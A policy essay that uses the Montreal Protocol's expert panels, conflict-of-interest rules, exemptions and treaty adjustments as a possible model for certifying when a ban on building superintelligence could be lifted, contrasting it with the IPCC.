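# The Montreal Protocol's expert panels and exemptions as a model for certifying that superintelligence is safe to build

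## The question: who would certify that superintelligence is safe, and what would follow

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, launched the statement in October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the backers, and by mid-2026 more than 71,000 people had signed. The signatories want the ban to stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in".

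The signatories did not say who would judge whether those conditions hold, or what would then happen in law. Governments have some experience with such questions from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Under it, panels of experts report to a yearly meeting of states, which can tighten binding limits on chemicals or grant exemptions from them. People who want a model for scientific consensus usually cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research but does not report to a meeting with such powers. The Montreal Protocol may be the better model for a ban that is meant to be lifted one day.

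### What the two conditions leave open

Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes that governments treat AI as they treat medicines. He made the proposal in a podcast debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, transcribed in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. A company would measure the benefits and harms of its system and submit the evidence to independent experts with no money at stake, who would approve the system or send it back. The United States approves medicines somewhat differently. The Food and Drug Administration often consults outside scientists, but its own officials make the decision.

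The Statement leaves the standard just as open. "Broad" could mean two-thirds of AI researchers or nearly all of them, and it may or may not include other disciplines. The Statement also doesn't say how much risk "safely" allows. The blogger thezvi, who signed it, doubts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and expects that people would have to settle for an acceptable level of risk, as they do with most things. Ball similarly pointed out in the debate that regulators ask an aircraft manufacturer to show that the turbine blades and many other parts meet technical standards, not to prove that a plane will never crash. Tegmark replied that the government ultimately wants a high-level figure, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure. The Statement sets no technical standards and gives no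 such figure.

*Say No To Reckless AI*, a 2026 campaign declaration, repeats both of the Statement's conditions almost word for word, but it calls for consensus that superintelligence *can* be built safely, where the Statement has *will*. The difference matters because a general review of the literature might answer whether superintelligence can be built safely, which is a question about the state of the science. Whether it will be also depends on who builds it, with what design and under whose supervision, and scientists could hardly agree on that without a particular project to assess.

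No panel of scientists can certify public buy-in. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) summarises a poll that the institute released when it launched the Statement, in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll is evidence of support for the ban, but it doesn't establish how to measure consent to ending it, or whether Americans could consent on behalf of everyone else.

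The phrase "not lifted before" sets minimum conditions for lifting the ban. Even if scientists agreed and the public approved, a government could keep the ban without contradicting the Statement. Lifting it would therefore require a further decision, and the Statement does not specify whether that decision would free every developer at once or only the one whose plans had satisfied the scientists.

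Defenders of the Statement see nothing wrong with these gaps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed it, called it common sense and said it was not "an actual detailed policy proposal", in a reply that thezvi reproduces. Tegmark compared it to the campaign against child labour, which people rightly wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That seems a fair defence of a petition. It is a weaker defence of the conditions for lifting the ban, because campaigners can leave the definition of a ban to lawyers, but a ban that can be lifted needs someone to decide whether its conditions have been met.

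Ball objected to the "until proven safe" part of the call for a ban, and wrote that he would have stayed silent about a call never to build superintelligence at all. He argued in the debate that to find out whether such a system is safe, someone has to build at least large parts of it in a confined setting. Under a ban, only a specially authorised group could do so, and that group would then hold a monopoly, perhaps a worldwide one. Even if one rejects his conclusion, the first request to a certifier would probably be for permission to do the research on which any consensus would have to rest, rather than for permission to release a finished superintelligence.

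A permanent ban avoids all of this. Two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, proposed one in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw superintelligence and lists no condition for lifting the prohibition, which Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes as permanent. The bill does provide for a board of independent experts, but the board would advise a new federal agency on enforcing the law. The bill would separately pause advanced AI development until the new agency is running and has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Anyone can check whether an agency exists and has published its rules, which is much easier than checking for broad scientific consensus.

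### The ozone treaty

Ozone is a form of oxygen. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and harms plants. In the twentieth century, industry began to make large quantities of compounds that destroy ozone, above all chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. According to the US ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA (2026), air currents carry these gases up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine and bromine atoms. Over Antarctica, those atoms interact with the particles of very cold clouds, and each southern spring the ozone thins into what scientists call the ozone hole.

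The ozone layer is recovering slowly. Unusual weather made the 2026 ozone hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but it would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air still held as much of these chemicals as it did in 2000. NOAA and NASA scientists still expect the layer to recover later this century.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is the reason ozone-depleting chemicals are declining. Its parties, the states (and the European Union) that have joined it, agree to limit how much they produce and consume of each chemical on the treaty's lists, known as a controlled substance. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A typical limit is a percentage of what a country produced or consumed in a base year. For the main CFCs the base year is 1986, and the limit for industrialised countries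 fell to 25% of that year's level in 1994 and to zero in 1996. Developing countries could delay compliance by ten years. The parties have tightened the limits several times since 1987, mostly through a procedure called adjustment, which binds every party without a new ratification.

The treaty now has 198 parties, which makes membership universal. The parties control nearly 100 ozone-depleting substances and have phased out 99% of them, according to *Facts and figures on ozone protection* by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. In 2016 they added 18 hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the controlled substances. HFCs do not harm ozone but warm the climate.

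The Montreal Protocol paragraph that sets a limit of zero for CFCs applies "save to the extent that the Parties decide to permit" production or consumption for uses they agree are essential. This is the essential-use exemption. Methyl bromide, a pesticide, has a similar critical-use exemption with its own criteria. An exemption allows a certain quantity for a certain use but leaves the limit in place, so everyone else remains at zero. To lift the control altogether, the parties would have to take the substance off the treaty's lists, which they also have the power to do. The Statement on Superintelligence uses the single word "lifted", whereas the treaty distinguishes between granting an exemption and removing a control.

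Experts come in through Article 6 of the treaty. At least every four years the parties must review their control measures in the light of current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and before each review they must convene panels of qualified people to supply it. As the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer*, a guide for new delegates, explains, there are three:

- The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the state of the ozone layer and the relevant atmospheric science. Hundreds of scientists contribute to its reports, the latest of which, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due in full at the end of this year.
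- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers what ozone loss does to human health and the environment.
- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (the technology panel) covers substitutes, uses, emissions and costs. It also reviews requests for exemptions, with the help of specialist groups called technical options committees.

All three report to the parties, who make decisions at an annual Meeting of the Parties. The most recent meeting, held in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026, adopted 22 decisions, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Some were about money, including $695 million for the fund that helps developing countries comply. In others, the parties answered questions the panels had reported on.

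### The IPCC

The United Nations Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization set up the IPCC in 1988 to tell governments what is known about climate change. Its volunteer authors assess published research and do no new research for it. Every six or seven years they produce a set of long reports on the physical science, the impacts and the options for cutting emissions. Representatives of its 195 member governments then approve the short summaries line by line, so that no government can easily disown the findings later. The IPCC aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Countries negotiate their climate commitments under a separate UN treaty, and an IPCC report does not change those commitments by itself.

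### Describing, advising and deciding

"Scientific consensus" can refer to three different jobs. A body of experts can describe the state of knowledge, such as how much chlorine the stratosphere contains and where it comes from. It can also advise on a particular request. For example, if a country asks to make forty tonnes of a banned chemical for a medical use, the experts can assess whether its officials have shown that no substitute will do and whether forty tonnes is the right amount. Finally, the body can make decisions that change what somebody may lawfully do.

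The ozone panels do the first two, describing and advising. The Scientific Assessment Panel mainly describes, while the technology panel does both. The technology panel's terms of reference, which the Ozone Secretariat quotes, allow it to offer recommendations "when specifically requested" but add that it "does not recommend policy". Recommendations and policy are harder to separate than this wording suggests, because a recommendation to grant a country fewer tonnes than it asked for is bound to feel like policy to the farmers concerned. But only the parties can grant or refuse the request.

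At the Kigali meeting, for example, the panels told the parties that the amount of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere did not match the emissions that countries had reported. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties responded with a decision that encourages countries to share data voluntarily and asks the Scientific Assessment Panel for more analysis. If the panels had held the power to decide, their finding might have led directly to a new obligation. It was also the parties who approved a new technology for destroying CFCs and related gases at the same meeting.

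The ozone treaty has no equivalent of Tegmark's independent experts, who look at the evidence and then approve or reject. Citing it as a case of scientists certifying something therefore gets the roles slightly wrong.

### The argument under test

The case for the ozone model over the IPCC can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Lifting a ban on superintelligence is a decision on a particular request.
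2. The ozone system has handled decisions on particular requests for decades.
3. The IPCC never has.
4. Therefore the ozone system is the closer precedent.

The first premise is the most open to challenge. It fits Tegmark's scheme, in which a company submits a system and evidence for it, and the research permits that Ball's objection points to. It fits less well with a ban that ends for everyone once scientists agree, and the Statement can also be read as that kind of ban. Several groups have since drafted international agreements on AI that include conditions for loosening the limits. Whether the premise fits each draft depends on whether those conditions involve an applicant or only a general finding that the world has become ready.

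A long record supports the second premise. The parties ruled on requests for halons, which are fire-extinguishing gases, and for the CFCs in asthma inhalers, and later on a great many requests for methyl bromide. It is less certain that they handled these requests well, especially those for methyl bromide, because the applicants included powerful parties that pressed for large quantities.

The third premise seems to hold if "request" means a request for permission. In 2015 the parties to the climate treaty did invite the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5 degrees of warming, and it delivered the report three years later. But they were asking for a description, and nobody was waiting for the IPCC's permission to do anything. The design of the newer AI panels modeled on the IPCC shows whether they have the same limit.

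Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the Montreal Protocol is a closer precedent than the IPCC, and it may still not be a close one. When the technology panel reviews an exemption, it already knows what the chemical does to the ozone layer and has to judge whether the applicant really needs it. Someone certifying a superintelligence would have to judge the danger itself, before anyone had seen such a system at work. The Protocol's approval of destruction technologies comes closest to this, because experts assess whether a process performs safely and well enough. It may therefore be a more useful precedent than the exemptions.

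## The technology panel: who sits on it and how it reaches a view

Tegmark wants experts with no money at stake to decide whether an AI system is safe. By contrast, many experts on the Montreal Protocol's technology panel, which reviews requests for exemptions, work for companies that make or use the chemicals under review, or that sell the replacements. These experts often know best whether a replacement works, and the parties to the protocol rely on rules about membership, reporting and disclosure to keep their advice honest. Scholars disagree about how well this has worked. The question matters for AI because much of the expertise is also in companies that would want permission to build superintelligence.

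### Membership

The parties adopted the panel's current terms of reference in 2012, in *Decision XXIV/8*. The panel should have about 18 to 22 members: two or three co-chairs, the co-chairs of the technical options committees, and two to four senior experts on subjects the others do not cover. The Ozone Secretariat currently lists five committees, on foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration and air conditioning. Each committee should have about 20 members. The parties aim to draw about half of all members from developing countries.

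Governments choose the panel's members. A government nominates a candidate, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them for up to four years, with no limit on reappointment. The co-chairs of each committee appoint its members after consulting the panel and the candidate's government. Since the committees do the detailed reviewing, other experts choose most of the people who first judge a request.

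Members serve in a personal capacity. They take no instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups, and nobody who currently represents a party to the treaty may join. Civil servants can still be members. According to the declarations in the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members* (TEAP is the panel's abbreviation), one of the three co-chairs in 2025 worked full-time for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which carries out the treaty in the United States and paid for her work on the panel. She declared that she did not help to develop significant government positions for the treaty's meetings. The other two were a consultant from Colombia, who often worked for UN agencies, and a professor of respiratory medicine from Manchester. Members promise to act in a personal capacity, and they can keep that promise while drawing a salary from an organisation with an interest in the result.

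The committee on medical and chemical uses has particularly many members from industry. The Ozone Secretariat's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members* reproduces signed declarations from 37 people, nearly all dated 2026, although the terms of reference provide for about 20 members. Nine of the 37 work for companies that make fluorinated gases or inhalers, including Chemours, AstraZeneca and GSK. About nine more advise such companies, chair one or act for a trade association. The rest are mostly doctors, academics, government staff and environmental consultants. One of the committee's three co-chairs is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese company that makes both controlled gases and their replacements. AGC funds the manager's participation.

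### From committee draft to report

A committee writes its report by consensus but must include minority views. The panel then reviews the report and forwards it to the parties. It may attach comments, but it can't change the text beyond editorial and factual corrections that the committee's co-chairs accept. If the panel's senior members think a committee has been too generous to an applicant, they therefore have to say so openly, alongside the committee's conclusion.

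Governments also cannot rewrite the panel's report, as they can the IPCC's summaries. Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015) write in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* that this was part of the treaty's strategy from the beginning, because the parties wanted advice "unedited and uncensored for political convenience". Stephen Andersen, the second author, recruited many of the panel's first experts and helped lead it.

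The meetings are closed to observers, and only members and people they designate see the drafts. An outsider can submit information, and the experts can invite that person to speak if they think it necessary. Anyone may also send comments on a report to the committee's co-chairs, who must respond. Closed meetings are useful because an engineer may admit in private that a competitor's product works. But readers of a unanimous report can't tell whether the members agreed from the start or some of them gave way.

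### Recommendations and policy

The panel does not recommend policy and may not judge the merits of a country's plans or regulations, but it has a standing duty to make recommendations on exemptions. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's schedule of the panel's future reports includes recommendations on essential-use and critical-use nominations for any year in which a government submits them.

The panel can recommend for or against an exemption without making policy because the parties make the policy first. They adopted criteria for essential uses in one decision and for critical uses of methyl bromide in another, and they asked the panel to apply those criteria to each nomination. If the experts find that a working substitute exists, they can recommend a refusal on that ground without taking a position on whether the treaty should allow exemptions at all. The parties are free to disagree with the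 recommendation.

Relying on technical experts works less well when a criterion is a value judgement. An essential use must be necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and a chemist has no special insight into what society needs. A panel on superintelligence would face the same difficulty more severely. Experts could in principle estimate whether a system's chance of causing a catastrophe is below a certain figure, but choosing that figure is a policy decision, and the Statement on Superintelligence doesn't include one. If governments didn't set one either, the experts would have to choose it themselves.

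### Conflicts of interest

The 2012 decision also contains guidelines on conflicts of interest. A conflict is a current interest of a member, or of the member's partner or dependant, that in a reasonable person's opinion significantly impairs the member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage, or appears to do either. Every year members declare their jobs, consultancies, shares, patents, research grants and advice to governments, as well as who pays for their work on the panel. They have 30 days to report any change.

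An interest that a member must declare is not necessarily a conflict. Members must declare a job at a chemical company, for example, but it disqualifies them from a piece of work only if it meets the definition of a conflict. Expired interests and possible future ones do not count as conflicts. Under the guidelines, a pending job application is a current interest, but the possibility that a member might apply for a job one day is not a conflict.

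A strong opinion does not count as a conflict of interest either. The parties expect the committees to balance different perspectives and affiliations as evenly as possible. Almost everyone who works on refrigerants for years forms views about them, so a rule against strong opinions would leave the panel with people who know little. Colleagues can also argue with an opinion, whereas a member's shares may influence a discussion without anyone mentioning them.

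A member who has a conflict steps back from the work concerned, which the guidelines call recusal. Depending on the case, the member stays out of both the discussion and the decision, or only the decision, though the guidelines also allow other arrangements. Even a fully recused member may answer colleagues' questions.

A member and the co-chairs are supposed to settle most questions of recusal by talking, with a mediator if necessary. They can consult an advisory body of diplomats who hold office in the treaty's meetings, but it cannot order anyone to step aside. If a panel member refuses, only a three-quarters majority of the other members can force a recusal. On a panel of 20, that would take 15 of the other 19, so five members could block it. Yet the panel needs only a two-thirds vote to dismiss the same person altogether, subject to an appeal to the Meeting of the Parties. Ordinary committee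 members have less protection, because their co-chairs can recuse them.

Confidentiality may be the weakest point. Members can withhold information to protect national security, court cases, future patents, or government and business secrets, but they must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. In 2026 one consultant on the medical and chemicals committee declined to name any clients, stated that no current contract created a conflict, and promised to step back if a later one did. That statement may well be accurate, but colleagues who don't know who the clients are can't easily tell which topics relate to them.

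### The dispute over industry experts

Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone treaty, defended the use of industry experts in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002). He began with two 1979 studies in which few industry experts took part. The Rand Corporation, a research institute, concluded that the United States could cut its use of CFCs by 25% at most, whatever the price. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences put the maximum at 50%. Supporters of deeper cuts did not have the technical knowledge to rebut the companies' claims. By 2002, countries had cut ozone-depleting chemicals by 95%.

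The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier researchers, because the treaty itself pushed companies to invent things that did not exist in 1979. Parson would probably agree, since much of his argument is about that push. The panel's organisers decided in 1988 that most of the knowledge they needed was in private companies, and Canan and colleagues describe how Andersen searched the world for volunteers among engineers, scientists, business leaders, regulators and campaigners. Most who joined the technical work came from companies that used the chemicals. The treaty had just required those companies' countries to halve their use of CFCs, further cuts looked likely, and the companies needed substitutes fast. On the panel, their engineers could work on the problem alongside competitors' engineers, with protection from antitrust law. According to Parson, they often reported that countries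 could cut further and faster than people had believed, and they usually turned out to be right or somewhat cautious.

Parson credited this to the mix of interests in each working group as well as to the members' good character. Members' employers wanted different things. The sellers of one substitute had to defend it against the sellers of another. All the sellers wanted CFCs to disappear quickly, but the companies that would have to buy the substitutes had reason to resist too fast a change. Because the members understood one another's technology, they could catch exaggerated claims.

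Critics argue that the panel was captured, meaning that industry came to steer the people who were supposed to advise on regulating it. The largest CFC producers, such as DuPont in the United States and ICI in Britain, developed replacements and so could profit from a phase-out. Some of the replacements also damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did, and others were HFCs, which warm the climate. On this view, the advice was good only as far as it suited the companies. The critics' main evidence is methyl bromide. Its producers had seats on the methyl bromide committee but no substitute to sell, and the committee split over how far farmers could do without the chemical.

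Parson's history partly answers the charge. It reports that the negotiators distrusted the CFC producers, who had obstructed controls for years, and kept the producers' experts off the panel until 1990, after it had finished its first assessment. The early findings that deep cuts were feasible therefore came largely from the producers' customers.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Brian Gareau, one of the critics, co-wrote the introduction with Canan and colleagues, and in it they concede that methyl bromide was an exception. Parson, writing before the methyl bromide exemptions began, also reported that when companies thought they could block further controls, they did not take part seriously and the panel's reports were technically weak. He reported too that experts stopped sharing what they knew when a judgement could bring large gains or losses to a particular company. Both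 accounts imply that industry experts give good advice when their employers benefit from an accurate answer, and worse advice otherwise. The CFC and methyl bromide cases fit that claim better than they fit a general verdict for or against industry experts.

The methyl bromide case also complicates the charge of capture. According to *Neoliberal Knowledge*, an academic article on the weakening of the treaty, the technical experts challenged US officials who supported industry's requests for large exemptions. If so, some of the pressure came from a government, and stricter conflict-of-interest rules for the experts would not have removed it.

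### Laboratories that want permission

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems employ many of the people best able to judge whether a more powerful system would be safe. They also hold the systems, the training records and the results of internal tests. If a certifier excluded everyone with money at stake, as Tegmark proposes, it would lose much of this knowledge and could have to rely largely on what companies chose to tell it, as the researchers of 1979 did.

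Under a ban on superintelligence, AI laboratories would gain when governments loosened the limits, unlike the companies that made CFC substitutes, which gained when the parties tightened them. In that respect the laboratories look more like methyl bromide producers, or like the CFC producers whom the negotiators at first kept out.

The companies that used CFCs are a more hopeful comparison. They helped because they faced cuts they could not stop. A laboratory facing a ban it could not stop would also have a reason to put its best people on safety, since that would be its only way to get permission. If Parson is right, this would work only while the laboratories believed the ban would hold, because those that expected to lobby it away would have much less reason to help.

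Even then, mistakes would come to light differently. If a manufacturer exaggerated how well a refrigerant worked, its refrigerators would soon fail to cool. A laboratory needs to convince the certifier that its system is safe, and if the certifier is wrong to agree, the first clear sign could be a disaster that affects everyone. The disaster would hurt the laboratory too, but people who stand to make a fortune from a project are not always good judges of its risks.

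The makers of competing substitutes kept one another honest, but rival laboratories might not. The laboratories have the overlapping knowledge that Parson considers necessary, and each would gladly look for flaws in another's application. However, they would all want a lenient standard, because each would hope to apply next. The first permission might also be so valuable that they would hide what they knew from one another. A panel would need members with similar technical knowledge whose employers would gain from a refusal. Companies that sell narrower AI tools, which a ban would leave legal, might supply some, though it is unclear how many of their staff know enough about the most advanced systems.

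The ozone guidelines do not treat a strong opinion as a conflict of interest, so a panel on AI under the same rule could include both researchers who expect superintelligence to end in catastrophe and researchers who are eager to build it. That seems right, since few people who have thought hard about the subject are neutral. The guidelines also count only current interests as conflicts, which is harder to defend. A researcher could leave a laboratory, sell any shares in it, review its application and later return to work there without having a conflict under the guidelines, as long as nobody had arranged the job in advance.

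The rules on recusal may be the most useful part to copy. Recused members of the technology panel can still present evidence and answer questions. Laboratory staff could do the same, while people without a stake in the application wrote the recommendation. But the technology panel's terms of reference give it no power to demand data from a company, so a panel with the same powers would see only what the laboratory chose to show it. Governments would have to go further than the ozone treaty and let the experts inspect and test the systems themselves.

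## How assessments became binding limits: the ozone treaty's adjustments since 1990

The Montreal Protocol's panels cannot change any country's obligations. If they report that a chemical does more harm than people thought, or that a substitute for it works, the legal limit stays the same until governments change it. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists seven meetings at which governments did so, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. Most of the adjustments made the limits stricter. Anyone using the treaty as a model for lifting a ban needs to know whether the panels' findings drove these changes, and whether the procedure has ever been used to loosen a limit.

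### The legal steps

Two provisions connect the panels to the limits. In the version that the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) reprints, which is still essentially the rule today, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Under Article 6, the parties assess their control measures at least every four years. They convene the panels at least a year beforehand, and the panels report within a year.
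2. Under Article 2(9), the parties may then change the limits on substances already on the treaty's lists, "based on the assessments". The secretariat must circulate any proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they may vote as a last resort. A proposal then needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the industrialised ones.
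4. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, notifies the parties. Six months later the new limits bind all of them, unless the decision sets a different date.

The word "may" in the second step leaves the parties free to do nothing. Under Article 6, the parties also make the assessments themselves, using information from the panels. The phrase "based on the assessments" therefore doesn't oblige governments to follow the panels' conclusions, and no panel finding automatically triggers a change.

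The fourth step is unusual in international law, where a state must normally consent to each new obligation. A party that votes against an adjustment is still bound by it unless it leaves the treaty. The United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995) shows how little formality this requires. In a notice dated 5 February 1996, the Secretary-General told governments that most of the limits they had agreed in Vienna the previous December would apply to all parties from 5 August.

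Originally, in 1987, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, so a few large consumers could together block a change. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) replaced that condition with the two separate majorities, which gave developing countries as a group a veto regardless of their consumption. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face a similar choice. If they weighted votes by computing power, the United States and China could probably block any decision, including one to keep a ban in place.

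No adjustment seems to have needed a vote. In 2007 all 191 parties agreed by consensus, according to *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*, an article on that year's changes. The possibility of a vote may still have mattered, because a country holding out alone would have known that the others could outvote it. Russia's conduct in 2007 doesn't show whether that possibility mattered. Its delegate warned that his country would struggle with the new dates but did not actively oppose them. He stressed that he wanted compromise and constructive cooperation, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 19* (2007), a report by a service that covers UN negotiations.

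### London and Copenhagen

The 1987 treaty required industrialised countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to stop increasing their use of halons. By 1992 they had agreed to give up both almost completely. The table gives the limits for industrialised countries as a percentage of their 1986 level.

| | Treaty of 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
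| Main CFCs | 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |
| Halons | 100% from 1992 | 50% from 1995, zero from 2000 | zero from 1994 |

The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* also let the parties cancel the planned reduction to 50% if two-thirds of them, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, agreed. An ordinary adjustment needed the support of parties representing only half of consumption. The parties never used the cancellation clause, and they removed it when they rewrote the paragraph in 1990. Since then, tightening a limit and loosening one have required the same majorities. Drafters of a conditional ban on superintelligence might prefer the 1987 arrangement, in which the planned cut took effect by default and cancelling it required more support than adding a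 new one.

Scientists learned a good deal about ozone loss between 1987 and the London meeting. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, which NASA had organised, reported losses about three times as large as expected. The treaty's own panels were set up later and published their first reports in 1989. Their scientists concluded that industrial chlorine and bromine were the main cause of the ozone hole, and that chlorine in the air would at least double in the next century even if every country obeyed the 1987 limits. Their technology experts reported that countries could cut their use of the controlled CFCs by more than 95% by 2000.

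The first finding showed that the existing limits would not protect the ozone layer, and the second gave governments a date for deeper cuts. In London they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, a slightly deeper cut than the technology experts had called possible. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reprints the London text, which also commits governments to review the CFC schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it.

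The panels reported again in 1991. The scientists had now found significant ozone loss in spring and summer, when people spend more time in the sun, and over the middle latitudes of both hemispheres, where many people live. The technology experts thought that industrialised countries could give up virtually all the controlled substances between 1995 and 1997. In Copenhagen the parties chose 1996 for CFCs, which was within that range. But they had already announced in London, before seeing any of this evidence, that they intended to speed up the phase-out. The panels' reports therefore probably had more influence on the new date than on the decision to move faster.

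When the parties brought the CFC phase-out date forward by four years in Copenhagen, they also allowed exemptions for essential uses. The London phase-out had allowed these for halons but not for CFCs. Such exemptions make an early deadline easier to accept because parties can ask for more time.

In 1995 the parties kept developing countries on the London schedule with a ten-year delay, rather than holding them to the Copenhagen dates, so they had until 2010 to give up CFCs. Adjustments bind every party, but they can set different requirements for different parties.

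### The 2007 acceleration

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) damage ozone less than CFCs do, and many companies switched to them in the 1990s. The parties always regarded them as a temporary solution. Until 2007, the schedule required industrialised countries to stop using them by 2030 and developing countries by 2040. At the Montreal meeting that year, the parties moved both deadlines a decade earlier.

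Under UNEP's *Decision XIX/6*, industrialised countries would cut HCFCs by 75% by 2010, by 90% by 2015 and completely by 2020, apart from 0.5% a year until 2030 for servicing existing equipment. Developing countries would freeze their use in 2013, cut it by 10% by 2015, and end it in 2030, apart from a servicing allowance. In return, the treaty's fund would have enough money to cover the agreed extra costs.

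The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that Stephen Andersen, then a co-chair of the technology panel, told the meeting that the panel recommended a faster phase-out. That sounds like a policy recommendation, which the panel is not supposed to make. The experts admitted that they had not examined whether the alternatives were cost-effective. Kuwait called a faster phase-out unrealistic, citing the growth of cities in Asia, rising HCFC consumption and a lack of alternative technologies. The European Community replied that alternatives existed for most uses.

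Governments then made six proposals and negotiated for four days, mostly in closed meetings. Much of the discussion was about money. China, the largest producer and until then the main opponent of faster cuts, gave way after securing commitments on funding and access to alternatives. Some observers also worried that the treaty's fund would lose its purpose, and perhaps its donors, if it had no new chemical to work on.

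Climate change was the other motive. HCFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and by some estimates the agreement would prevent up to five times the emissions that countries had promised to cut in the first period of the Kyoto Protocol. The US delegation was especially keen on climate action outside the UN climate talks. The European Union had to change little to meet the new dates, since its law was already stricter, as EFCTC (2007), a trade body for makers of these gases, noted.

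### What drove the tightening

Scholars have argued for decades about how much of this the experts caused. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas credited an "epistemic community" of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who he said persuaded governments first and then industry. Karen Litfin, also a political scientist, objected in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the same findings could support weak or strong controls. She thought the outcome depended on who presented the findings to negotiators and how, and that the shock of the ozone hole helped those who argued for precaution.

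The legal scholar Cass Sunstein put more weight on self-interest in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). US officials had calculated that controls on CFCs would be worth far more to Americans than they cost, even if the United States acted alone, and American producers expected to do well in the market for substitutes. In Edward Parson's account, the technology panel played a central role. Its reports that deeper cuts were possible let governments set stricter limits, which led companies to look for more substitutes.

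The adjustments themselves provide only limited evidence that the experts were in charge. The parties adopted most of them "on the basis of assessments made pursuant to Article 6", but that phrase is a legal formula and would probably be there whatever the parties' reasons were. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, which also reprints later adjustments, shows that the parties used the same words in 1997 when they gave developing countries a new way to calculate their baseline for production, a change that no discovery about the stratosphere could have required.

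The behaviour of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, is better evidence, but it fits both Haas's explanation and Sunstein's. In March 1988, less than two weeks after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs. The timing suggests that the science changed the company's position. But DuPont had also been working on replacements, and a ban on CFCs would create a market for them. Without replacements to sell, it might have resisted for longer.

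Sunstein's explanation, which rests on national self-interest, also depends to some extent on the scientists. Officials could calculate what controls were worth to Americans only because researchers had estimated how much ozone the world would lose and how many skin cancers would follow.

Neither the availability of cheap substitutes nor the findings about the ozone layer fully explains the phase-out dates. Governments set an earlier date for halons than for CFCs, even though companies had fewer direct replacements for halons. Developing countries received ten more years to phase out the same chemicals, although a tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released. The different deadlines reflect what each group of countries could afford and was willing to sign.

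The HCFC case is the hardest to explain with Haas's argument. Scientists knew from the start that HCFCs damage ozone, and developing countries had strongly opposed a faster phase-out when it first came up, about six years before the Montreal meeting. The main changes by 2007 were the offer of money and the interest in climate policy. The technology panel's advice helped, but it is hard to argue that it was decisive.

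Parson's account seems to fit the CFC adjustments best and the 2007 adjustment less well. It explains why governments could set CFC phase-out dates before industry had all the substitutes, and why they kept moving those dates earlier. The cases suggest that findings about harm led governments to consider a stricter limit, technical advice influenced how early it could take effect, and money and commercial interest decided whether enough countries would accept it.

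In 1990 and 1992, important companies stood to gain from stricter limits, or at least had stopped fighting them. The CFC adjustments therefore don't show how well governments would weigh expert advice if the most powerful companies were all pressing for permission, as AI laboratories probably would under a ban on superintelligence.

### Chemicals that are not on the lists

The parties can adjust only limits that are already in the treaty. To add a chemical to the lists or remove one, they must amend the treaty under Article 2(10), and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

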